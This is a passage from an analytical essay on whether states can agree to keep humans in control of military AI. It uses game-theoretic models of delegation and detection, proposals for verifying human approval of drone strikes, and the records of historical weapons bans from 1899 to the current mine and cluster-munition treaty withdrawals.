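Even so, officials often treat speed as decisive. In a memo of 9 January 2026 to the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026), Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) finds the same priority in NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June. Annett, writing for the U.S. National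 Defense University, also expects faster decisions to be decisive, and notes that the emphasis on speed leaves less room for multinational norms.

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) describes how faster forces push adversaries to match their speed, which leaves everyone less time for human judgment. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans called the choice between limiting military AI and keeping up with adversaries a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

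### The delegation game

In a prisoner's dilemma, two sides acting separately reach an outcome that both like less than one they could have reached by cooperating. Suppose two states each choose between keeping people in charge of military decisions and delegating those decisions to AI. The table shows how much one state values each outcome, in invented units. The other state's values mirror these.

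| | Rival keeps control | Rival delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State keeps control | R = 3 | 1 |
| State delegates | T = 4 | P = 2 |

The state does better by delegating, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps control, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival delegates. The rival reasons the same way, so both delegate and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept control.

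*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, presents limits on autonomous weapons as this kind of game. A defence minister must either accept a verifiable limit or speed up development. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up, the standard answer when each side acts alone, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit. Accepting the limit benefits the minister's country only if the rival also holds back, so the minister would need a way to make sure it does.

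### When an agreement holds

Suppose the two states agree to keep people in charge, and one considers delegating in secret. With probability q, the rival finds out in time and delegates too, so the cheat gets only P. Otherwise the cheat gets T. Cheating is therefore worth qP + (1 − q)T on average, and keeping the agreement is worth R. The state keeps the agreement if

R ≥ qP + (1 − q)T,

which rearranges to

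q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator is what a side gains by cheating successfully, and the denominator is what a cheating side loses by getting caught. R is 3 throughout the table below.

| Situation | T | P | Chance of catching a cheat must be at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| A battlefield success makes delegating alone look better | 5 | 2 | 2/3 |
| A spectacular success | 8 | 2 | 5/6 |
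| The first success also makes a world where both delegate look less bad | 5 | 2.5 | 4/5 |

A battlefield success that raises T thus makes an agreement harder to keep, even if no officer becomes more trusting or checks less carefully. This happens on both sides, because the rival can read about the success and conclude that it too would gain by cheating. Governments act on what they believe T to be, even if they overrate the success.

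The formula also assumes that the rival catches the cheater early enough to remove the advantage. According to CSET's *AI Verification*, the American official Paul Nitze set the standard that verification of nuclear treaties should detect any militarily significant violation in time for an effective response. If T is 5 and the rival discovers the cheating only halfway through, the cheater's payoff averages 3.5, which is more than the 3 for honesty. Even certain detection would then be too weak a deterrent without a further punishment, such as sanctions. If the chance of this late detection were two thirds, the sanctions would have to reduce a caught cheater's payoff by at least 1.5.

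### Where the game may be wrong

Delegating may bring no advantage. If a fast targeting system produces more strikes but doesn't help win the war, T may be no higher than R, in which case neither state has a reason to cheat.

Leaders also dislike losing control, which makes delegating less attractive to them. This probably restrains them most with nuclear weapons. But a ruler who fears disloyal officers might think a machine would be easier to control, so the same dislike could also encourage delegation.

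The risk of accidents also makes delegation less tempting. If delegation carries a 5 per cent chance of an accident that costs 20 units, its average value falls by 1. T then drops from 5 to 4 and P from 2 to 1, and the required chance of catching a cheat falls from 2/3 to 1/3. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) relays an argument that such accidents could be especially costly, because the victim may take one for aggression if the other state can't explain why its AI attacked or promise that it won't happen again. However, this risk restrains only governments that take it seriously, and a long run of apparent successes may persuade them that it's small.

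Fujimoto and Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory also suggest that each nation might do best to insist that its adversaries keep human control. This fits the game, in which a state always does better when its rival holds back from delegating. A state has another reason to want this if it fears that its rival's machines will malfunction.

A more basic objection is that one side may not prefer mutual restraint. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the status quo and have no interest in stability as the United States understands it. A state that expects to win a race may have a higher P than R. With P at 3.5 and T at 4, the formula requires an impossible detection chance of 2. The objection may also apply to the United States, since Hegseth's memo makes "Military AI Dominance" the goal.

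Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that both sides have to be open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it, and doubts that they are now. But an analysis in War on the Rocks concludes from a range of past cases that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

### When reassurance is enough

If neither state wants to be the only one to delegate, each needs only confidence that the other will hold back in order to hold back itself. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. *GT-HarmBench* models the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt and races to build new capabilities as a prisoner's dilemma.

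Suppose delegating is worth 2 whatever the rival does, because the accidents it causes cancel out any advantage of going first. Keeping control is still worth 3 if the rival also keeps control and 1 if the rival delegates. A state that thinks its rival will keep control with probability p then expects 3p + (1 − p) from keeping control, which is at least as good as delegating if p is at least 1/2.

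A rival's success in war can also damage this arrangement. If its results suggest that an army with people in charge would fare terribly against it, the 1 might fall to 0, and the state would then have to be at least two thirds sure that the rival will show restraint.

Outsiders can't easily tell which game two states are playing, because in both games the states may delegate and blame each other. The states may also misjudge each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds that China does not yet appear bent on racing to build AI far beyond human ability, although American leaders describe a race. The paper is mostly about that more advanced technology, but governments could make the same mistake about weapons. If they do, open demonstrations and sharing information could help a lot, because a state that doesn't want to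 cheat benefits from showing others that it isn't cheating.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Fear of a rival's speed can also be dangerous in a crisis, after both sides have chosen their weapons. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Schelling (1958) analysed how two sides may be drawn into attacking even though both would rather not fight. His example was a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. The burglar may only want to leave, but may shoot because the householder looks ready to shoot. The householder can guess this and so has a reason to shoot first, and the burglar can guess that too.

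Schelling described a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear of what the other fears makes an attack more likely. Suppose each side has a 4 per cent chance of attacking for its own reasons, and adds half of whatever chance it sees in the other. Each side's total chance is then 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, or 8 per cent. If shorter warning times make each side add three quarters instead of half, the total is 16 per cent. This assumes that each side reacts to the other's fear, and Schelling's harder question was whether rational players ever would.

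Warning systems are one way this could happen. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling notes that a system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, guarding more strictly against one error generally means accepting more of the other. A state facing a faster enemy has reason to guard against missing an attack, so it will probably react to more false alarms. Its enemy knows this and has more reason to be nervous. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis".

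Delegation makes this worse if machines launch attacks in response to such warnings. Two presidents can telephone each other, but a call won't slow down two programs unless someone has built in a delay. Faster defences could have the opposite effect, because a commander whose guns can shoot down a drone in its last few seconds doesn't need to attack the launch site first. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, would allow some such automatic defences, but want them to wait for a human decision as long as they safely can.

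Enemies can share an interest in such delays. In a Cold War essay reprinted in *Daedalus*, Schelling (2005) called for "military collaboration with potential enemies" to make war less likely or less violent. For example, two states could agree to keep their autonomous drones a certain distance from each other's forces without limiting how many drones they own.

### Why human control is hard to check

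Inspectors have usually been able to measure what a treaty limited. Fujimoto and Benz describe two missiles that looked the same from outside, though the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Satellites can also count launchers, ships and bombers.

Satellite images can't show whether a drone waits for a person's approval before attacking. Gubrud and Altmann point out that a weapon able to find, track and rank targets under supervision might need only "a (software) switch" to attack without it. Even if an armed force let inspectors examine the code, it could install a different version as soon as they left. Hegseth's memo calls for new commercial models to reach American forces within 30 days of public release, so by the end of a three-month inspection, troops might have already replaced the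 software being inspected.

Inspectors can't reliably predict an AI's behaviour by looking inside it, either. Fujimoto and Benz find that research into the inner workings of neural networks is not yet mature enough to provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept. They also conclude that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

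Decision-support systems are harder still to verify, since armed forces rarely publish how their officers review targets.

### How much inspection a state can tolerate

Inspection can also give away secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. If no level of access does both, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

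In the delegation game, the temptation to cheat, T, sets the lowest workable chance of detection, q, and the danger of spying sets the highest. Suppose a state can tolerate only enough access to give its rival a 1/2 chance of catching it cheating. An agreement is then just possible if T is 4. If a battlefield success raises T to 5, the rival needs a 2/3 chance, and the agreement fails even though the inspections are as good as before.

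Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, rivals could always make a deal, however large the temptation to cheat and however little they trusted each other. In the delegation game, too, a cheat who is certain to be caught in time gets P, which is less than R.

They support the argument with three groups of cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq had no banned weapons left to hide. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure Germany stayed weaker. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could check by espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor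 from outside.

The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending over two centuries. This suggests the problem is common, but fear of spying didn't necessarily cause 40 per cent of failures, since other obstacles may have been enough on their own. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) emphasises politics instead, and argues that verification needs "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". Coe and Vaynman would reply that sufficient monitoring makes trust unnecessary, but governments still need some trust before they let inspectors in.

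Autonomous weapons look like a bad case for either theory. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be severe when a capability is small, quick to produce, similar to civilian technology and kept near other secrets. Software fits all four descriptions. The code that shows whether a drone needs approval may also show how it recognises tanks and how an enemy could fool it.

### Sealed records of each attack

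Under the most developed proposal, states would prove after each attack that a person ordered it, without having their software inspected. Gubrud and Altmann suggested this in 2013, and Altmann restated it in 2024. The control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander. The weapon would separately record when it fired. The state that owns the weapon would keep both records.

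A device at the control station would then compute a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original and that can't be used to reconstruct it. The device would add the time and send both to the weapon. If the weapon stored the code and fired after that time, this would be evidence that the station and the weapon were in contact and that the order came before the shot. An international organisation would collect the codes. Months later, once the details no longer mattered to the fighting, it could ask for some of the original records and check that they produced the same codes.

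This answers much of Coe and Vaynman's objection, because outsiders see nothing useful during the war. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, rates arms control agreements on six aspects of verification, including inspectors' independence and how much access they get. Altmann's scheme would do well on independence but would deliberately give inspectors little access. The drawback is delay, since a state that expected to win within a few months might cheat and accept the consequences later.

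A random sample of records could still catch cheating fairly often. Suppose a state carries out 10,000 drone attacks, of which 1 per cent lack a valid human order. The chance that n randomly chosen records include at least one of these is about 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Inspectors would need to check about 69 records for a 1/2 chance of finding one, and about 110 for a 2/3 chance. That's a manageable number, but the calculation holds only if the state has recorded every attack and can't fake a valid order.

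*Hearsay* (2026) studies the records kept by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as sending email. It doesn't count a log as tamper-evident if the system has only signed its own record, and requires something from outside, such as a second record-keeper. Altmann's scheme meets this requirement once the organisation holds the codes. But a hash proves only that a record hasn't changed since someone sealed it, so a record faked before sealing would also pass.

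Missing records are a bigger problem. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) separates integrity (nobody has altered the entries) from completeness (every event has an entry). In an invented example, a company claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment. Its agent's log shows that a user confirmed one such email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for it. An auditor with only the agent's log might have accepted the claim. If the server's log had been lost, Zhao would call the case undecidable rather than compliant.

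In a war, the side under attack could provide the second record. It knows roughly when and where drones hit it, and could ask the organisation to demand the matching files. But it would have a motive to invent attacks, so the organisation would also want wreckage or images.

Cheap drones make the scheme harder to apply in two ways. Altmann thinks it would add negligible cost to remotely operated weapons. That's plausible for a large aircraft, but less so when armies use a million small drones and each needs a registered device. Many also lose their radio link just before impact. For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann proposes sending the data to the control station before the attack. This could work for Ukrainian terminal guidance if the pilot's choice of target were recorded before the link dropped, but a drone built to find targets without any link would have no such choice to record.

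No log can show what an approver understood, and Zhao says the same of office software. But a log could show how long the officer spent on a target and which evidence they opened, so it could at least expose a 20-second review. Gubrud and Altmann would go further and require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on machine recognition. The Pentagon would almost certainly reject that rule, because Maven exists largely to provide machine recognition.

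### Inspecting the wreckage

Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests that investigators could also look for evidence of autonomy after a suspicious attack. The drones may have reacted faster than a person could, or attacked in such numbers that nobody could have steered each one. Wreckage may contain flight logs and images. A drone with no means of receiving commands probably operated by itself. A drone without a chip designed for AI probably couldn't have, although this clue will become less useful if ordinary chips get better at running AI software.

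Each clue can mislead. Hundreds of drones following programmed GPS routes may look like an autonomous swarm. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring sometimes misses a cheat but never leads to a false accusation, which seems too optimistic here. Suppose an honest state has a 20 per cent chance of a false accusation that ends the agreement. With T at 4, honesty is then worth 2.8 instead of 3, and the required chance of catching a cheat rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

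Known cases also show how long it can take to learn what happened. A March 2021 UN report alleged that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the drones this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could do it.

A later case is clearer because the drones' maker talked about it. In 2024, a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI identified the targets and that "we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that this was probably the first time autonomous drones killed people, and reports that such weapons also killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Altmann wrote in April 2024 that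 weapons that search an area for targets did not yet exist, except possibly as early models. He hoped to ban them before anyone used them, but that is no longer possible.

A treaty could give inspectors a right to investigate such attacks, but states might not use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to demand inspections at short notice, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that none had taken place.

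### Limits on what outsiders can see

States could instead limit physical features. Altmann thinks a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be easiest to verify, since inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. But about 40 countries already had armed drones when he wrote, and he doesn't expect them to give up those drones soon.

Limits on range and payload are more realistic. Inspectors can measure an airframe, its fuel or battery, and the weight it carries. If every drone able to attack without approval had a short range and a small warhead, secretly switching off the approval step would bring less advantage. T would fall, and a lower chance of detection would be enough. But drones under human control may look identical, so the limits would have to apply to them too, and armies value those drones for their range.

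Gubrud and Altmann support a ban on autonomous attacks on people, even by defensive systems. Such a ban has a strong moral basis but is harder to check from outside. An armour-piercing warhead suggests that a drone is meant for vehicles, but the same drone could hit a soldier if its software allowed it.

Fujimoto and Benz propose measuring the computing power that armed forces use to develop AI, which inspectors might monitor with tamper-resistant equipment. They say the link between computing power and military risk is still an untested hypothesis. The link seems more plausible for large planning models than for drones, which can recognise vehicles with small programs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspections of military production sites could be feasible in two to four years, but lists a lack of political will and the loss of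 privacy as likely major barriers. Inspectors would look for especially powerful new weapons, which are easier to notice than a changed setting on an old drone.

### Demonstrations, places and time limits

A state could invite observers to watch its weapons wait for human approval. Even many successful demonstrations would provide little evidence that the state wasn't cheating, because it could load different software for the visit. Demonstrations are more useful for reassurance, when a state wants to hold back and needs a way to show its rival that it is doing so.

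Watching a rival's tests may reveal more. Gubrud and Altmann expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive trials, and large-scale trials would be hard to hide. That's still plausible for big swarms. But the attack near Bakhmut used only ten drones, and a project in Hegseth's memo aims to speed up AI-enabled simulation, which could move some testing indoors.

Restrictions on place and duration would limit the harm from an autonomous weapon without banning it. States might allow such weapons only at sea, or only for 30 minutes after launch. Outsiders can roughly estimate a drone's maximum flight time from its battery size, though the drone could also land and wait. The people hit by an attack usually know where it happened. But if the rule applies only to autonomous weapons, investigators still have to establish whether a person chose the target. Banning all armed drone attacks inside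 cities would avoid that question, but it would also forbid strikes directed by a pilot, and armies that depend on those strikes would be unlikely to accept the ban.

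## When bans agreed in advance have held

Armed forces have sometimes accepted bans on weapons that might have been useful to them, including a few that nobody had built yet. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared attempts at arms control from ancient India to the present. They counted an attempt as a success if it restrained states, even if a few broke the rules. The table lists the modern cases most relevant to bans agreed in advance. It includes three cases in which armed forces already had the weapon, for comparison.

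| Agreement | The weapon at the time | Did the ban hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projectiles from balloons (1899) | Balloons in small-scale use | Lapsed, and airships bombed cities from 1914 |
| Gas-filled projectiles (1899) | No large-scale use yet | No |
| Gas in war (1925) | Heavy use in the First World War | Mostly, between powers that could retaliate |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning (1930, 1936) | In wide use | No |
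| Weapons of mass destruction in space (1967) | Possible, but not in place | Yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction on the seabed (1971) | Possible, but not in place | Yes |
| Biological weapons (1972) | Military programmes existed | Mostly, with a huge Soviet violation |
| Hostile changes to the environment (1977) | Mostly speculative | Yes |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Close to fielding | Yes |

Four of the six early bans held, which is mildly encouraging. But six is a small sample, and a ban can seem to hold because nobody wanted the weapon.

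### The ban that ran out

Russia proposed the ban on projectiles from balloons before the 1899 peace conference at The Hague. According to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, armies had used balloons only on a small scale, but there was much speculation about what aircraft might do later. The drafters allowed for this by including "other new methods of a similar nature" in the text, which the ICRC reproduces, so the ban would have applied to aeroplanes, which first flew four years later.

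But the ban lasted only five years, and applied only to wars between states that had joined it. It ended in September 1905, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank. A 1907 renewal, printed in *Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1915), was to run until the close of a third peace conference, which never met. Several major powers, including Germany, did not join the renewal.

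Within weeks after war broke out in 1914, a German airship bombed Liège in Belgium and killed nine civilians. German air raids later killed about 1,400 people in Britain. The original ban had covered only years in which aircraft could do little damage. A five-year pause on autonomous weapons could have the same flaw, because governments might agree to it while the weapons were poor and let it lapse once the weapons worked.

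### Why gas stayed in storage and submarines did not

The 1899 ban on gas covered only gas delivered by projectile. In April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French lines. When this drew protests, Germany replied that it had fired no projectiles. This was a poor defence, since Germany had already fired gas shells at British and Russian troops, to little effect. Both sides were soon firing gas from artillery.

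The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned gas again, and this time the ban mostly held. All the major powers had chemical weapons during the Second World War, and hardly any used them in battle. Scharre and Lamberth think this was partly because gas had disappointed its users. It had killed about 90,000 of the 17 million people who died in the First World War and had little effect on the outcome. Each side also expected the other to retaliate in kind. Japan did use gas against China, which had none.

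Two other reasons apply more directly to delegation. Schelling argued that "no gas" was a line both sides could recognise without discussing it, while "some gas" would have raised questions about where, when and how much. Governments also kept their gas in central stores, so no junior officer could start using it by mistake.

Restraint in bombing cities had neither advantage. Britain and Germany at first tried to bomb only military targets in each other's territory, although their bombs often missed. On 24 August 1940, German crews got lost at night and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and both sides soon gave up trying to spare civilians. The rule had depended on every bomber crew navigating accurately, just as a rule about how carefully officers check targets would depend on every officer.

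The rules for submarines had a more basic fault because submarines could not easily follow them. Under the law of naval warfare, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before attacking it and get the crew to safety before sinking it. But submarines were very vulnerable on the surface and had no room for extra people. In the First World War, Britain also armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on submarines or ram them. Germany alternated between restraint and attack, then abandoned all limits in January 1917.

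After the First World War, Britain proposed banning submarines altogether. France and others refused, so the treaties of 1930 and 1936 repeated rules that had already failed. When Britain declared war in September 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the rules, but Germany allowed exceptions within weeks. The U.S. Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare a few hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

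Submarines depended on stealth, and the rules required them to give it up. Armed forces buy targeting software largely for its speed, so a rule requiring half an hour of human review for every target could fail in a hard war for the same reason.

### Space, the seabed, the weather and lasers

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing weapons of mass destruction in space and any weapon on the moon. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor beyond 12 miles from the coast. Soviet negotiators wanted to demilitarise the seabed completely and inspect every installation. The United States refused because it relied on underwater sensors to track submarines. The two governments settled for the narrower ban and left each state to watch for violations itself, since a nuclear installation on the seabed would be hard to conceal.

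Scharre and Lamberth attribute such successes to a clear line, the small number of states that could have broken it, and the low value of the banned weapons. The last reason alone may explain the seabed treaty's success. A missile submarine can do nearly everything a fixed launcher on the ocean floor could, and is harder to find, so the treaty probably did not stop anyone from building such a launcher.

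The 1977 convention on environmental modification is even weaker evidence. The United States had worried that armies might learn to use the environment as a weapon, and it renounced the idea in 1972 before seeking a treaty. The convention bans the hostile use of techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". States have kept to it, but they may not have given up a usable weapon, because nobody has shown that they could reliably direct a storm at an enemy.

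The ban on blinding lasers is a better test, because many armed forces could have built the weapon. In 1995 the members of the CCW prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. It helped that the ban was narrow enough to allow dazzlers, which blind people temporarily, so armed forces could still get much of the same military effect legally.

Drones that pick their own targets have substitutes too. In Ukraine, pilots can mark a target before the radio link fails or steer the drone through an optical fibre. While those methods work, an army would give up less by accepting a ban on drones that hunt people on their own. It would give up more if it ran short of pilots or needed to attack beyond the reach of a fibre or radio link.

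### A treaty without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It was not strictly an advance ban, since states had already worked on such weapons. While the Soviet Union was signing it, its scientists were building a second generation of these weapons in a vast secret programme that continued into the 1990s.

The convention has no inspection system. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nuclear treaties with strong inspections have done better. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of treaty has had no known major failures, while weaker earlier systems had significant ones. On this basis, it expresses qualified optimism about AI treaties,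 but mainly those that limit development requiring enormous computing power. A drone's approval setting is much easier to hide than a large computing centre or a germ factory.

Scharre and Lamberth still rate the biological weapons ban as generally successful, because most states seem to have kept it. Secrecy also prevented the Soviet Union from openly threatening enemies with biological weapons, since it denied having them. A state that secretly let machines approve strikes would not have this problem, because it could use the extra speed without telling anyone.

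### How AI delegation compares

Scharre and Lamberth say success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value, which matters most, against how horrible it seems. A workable limit needs a clear line, few enough states, and some way to see whether others comply. States also have to fear that if they break the limit, their enemies will do the same to them.

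Whether a limit is legally binding seems to matter little. States broke binding treaties in both world wars. The United States and the Soviet Union had no agreement on neutron bombs, which kill people but leave most buildings standing, yet they avoided an arms race in them.

The table applies these conditions to three kinds of delegation. The ratings are rough, and Scharre and Lamberth do not score AI this way. "Good" means the condition favours a lasting limit.

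| Condition | Autonomous weapons that attack people | Decision-support systems for targeting | Machines that launch nuclear weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Military value | Mixed: useful under jamming, but substitutes exist | Poor: very useful and in wide use | Good: little value to states with forces that can survive an attack |
| Horror | Good: a machine picks a person to kill | Poor: looks like office software | Good: one error could kill millions |
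| Clear line | Mixed: clear in principle, blurred by drones that steer themselves | Poor: "some AI" is as vague as "some gas" | Mixed: clear for the launch order, not for warning and advice |
| Number of states | Poor: many states and armed groups can build them | Poor: any state can buy software | Good: nine |
| Verification | Poor: some evidence in wreckage | Poor: depends on how officers work | Poor: inside the most secret systems |
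| Reciprocity | Mixed: a weaker enemy may be able to reply in kind | Poor: neither side sees the other's restraint | Mixed: leaders have their own reasons to keep control |

Decision support does badly on every condition. It most resembles bombing and submarine warfare, where governments tried and failed to regulate how their forces used a valuable weapon. A ban on particular uses might work better than general rules about care. Governments could, for example, forbid software from nominating individuals as targets, though outsiders would still struggle to check compliance.

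A ban on automatic nuclear launch has a much better chance of holding. It has a lot in common with the seabed ban, except that satellites can't show how a launch order is made. The most likely exception is a small nuclear state that fears a first strike.

Autonomous weapons that attack people fall between the two. They are cheap enough for armed groups to build, which makes a universal ban almost impossible. But this also means that a powerful army that uses them may soon face them itself, and that risk can restrain it. In the Second World War, Germany and Japan used gas only against people who could not retaliate with it.

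The number of states matters most if one violation would end the agreement. As an invented example, suppose each member has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a ban within ten years, independently of the others. The chance of at least one violation is then 2 per cent with two members, about 9 per cent with nine and 80 per cent with 160. A large treaty can survive some violations, as the Biological Weapons Convention did, but only if most members don't need everyone else to comply. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) notes that even the most successful prohibitions have failed to stop rogue regimes and terrorists.

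Maas, in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, draws lessons from nuclear weapons and adds conditions that people can influence more easily. Institutions that embed a norm can slow or even reverse the spread of a weapon, and organised communities of experts can get arms control started. Such communities would be especially useful for AI, because diplomats have to set limits on technology that changes every few months.

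Maas also warns that many military AI systems will remain prone to "normal accidents", which are hard to foresee because they arise from interactions among the parts of a complex system. Maas concludes that promises of meaningful human control are largely inadequate. If so, an army could obey a rule requiring human approval and still attack the wrong people, which strengthens the case for banning some uses outright. The argument is less persuasive for simple systems that engineers can test thoroughly, such as guns that shoot down mortar rounds.

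### Do bans last only on weapons nobody wanted?

One objection to these successes is that states ban only weapons they consider useless. They gave up seabed bases and weather weapons, which they hardly wanted, but kept the submarines and bombers they did want. On this view, a ban on military AI will last only until AI proves useful in battle.

Scharre and Lamberth concede that many successful bans cover weapons that are not very effective. But gas had some military value. Even the threat of it forces troops to fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and view, and this helps the attacker. Expanding bullets are a clearer case of a useful weapon. They flatten inside the body, which makes them better at stopping a person and less likely to pass through and hit someone behind. Police forces use them for those reasons, yet armies have mostly kept to the 1899 ban.

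The superpowers also limited weapons they valued highly. From 1972 to 2002, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of missiles already in service. It lasted until 2019, although Russia had been violating it for years by then. Earlier, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and its successors had limited the largest warships of five navies for 14 years.

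The Non-Proliferation Treaty covers nuclear weapons, the most powerful weapons that exist. When it took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 nuclear states within a few decades, and today there are nine. The treaty can't be credited with the whole difference, because the forecast may have been too high and American protection also gave some allies less reason to build a bomb.

The objection is therefore too strong, but these examples give only limited reason to expect a ban on delegating military decisions to AI to hold. States could easily give up expanding bullets because ordinary bullets also kill. The missile and naval treaties involved few states, which could see much of what the others were building, and the treaties ended when the balance of power changed. Only one of the three kinds of delegation, nuclear launch, involves so few states, and none is as easy to observe as the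 weapons those treaties limited.

### Leaving the mine and cluster-munition treaties

By the mid-1990s, there were more than 110 million landmines in 68 countries, and they were killing thousands of civilians. A 1980 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) required armies to keep mines away from civilians and mark minefields, but many ignored it. When CCW members could not agree on a ban, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate one outside the CCW, and 122 of them signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

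Five members have left the treaty because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawals in December 2025. Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) counts 162 remaining members, so the treaty has lost only about 3 per cent of its membership. But of the six NATO countries that share a land border with Russia, only Norway is still in the treaty. The states that left are mostly the ones with the most use for mines, as the objection would predict.

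Ukraine could not follow them, because the treaty does not allow members to withdraw during an armed conflict. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't permit this either. UN News (2025) describes signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines that drones had apparently dropped.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions has had similar trouble. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Lithuania left in March 2025, which the ICRC called unprecedented for a global humanitarian treaty. Even so, Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed case of a member using, producing or transferring cluster munitions since joining. That excellent record partly reflects who joined. Russia and Ukraine, which are not members, have both used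 cluster munitions in their war, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*.

These treaties did not have to ban everything. The mine ban covers mines that explode when a person comes near or touches them, but allows mines designed for vehicles. Once laid, a mine attacks without further human action, so by joining the ban most governments have already outlawed one crude way of letting a machine decide when to kill a person. Gubrud and Altmann's proposed ban on autonomous attacks on people makes a similar distinction.

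In the cluster-munition treaty, by contrast, the drafters treated automatic targeting as a protection for civilians, because a submunition that looks for a tank is less likely to hit whatever else is below. The treaty exempts a weapon that releases fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs over 4 kilograms, can destroy and deactivate itself, and is designed to "detect and engage a single target object". Armies will also argue that automatic targeting in autonomous drones protects civilians, and they will sometimes be right.

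### What a norm can do when some states ignore it

A ban can change behaviour even among states that reject it. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for about three decades it made no new anti-personnel mines and used none except in one incident in Afghanistan in 2002. The stigma the treaty attached to mines probably contributed, though the United States also had less need for them than a country defending a long border.

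This restraint is now weakening. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) reports that the United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, breaking a 32-year moratorium on exports. In December 2025 Hegseth ordered a new policy that removes geographic limits on using mines and lets senior regional commanders decide when to use some types.

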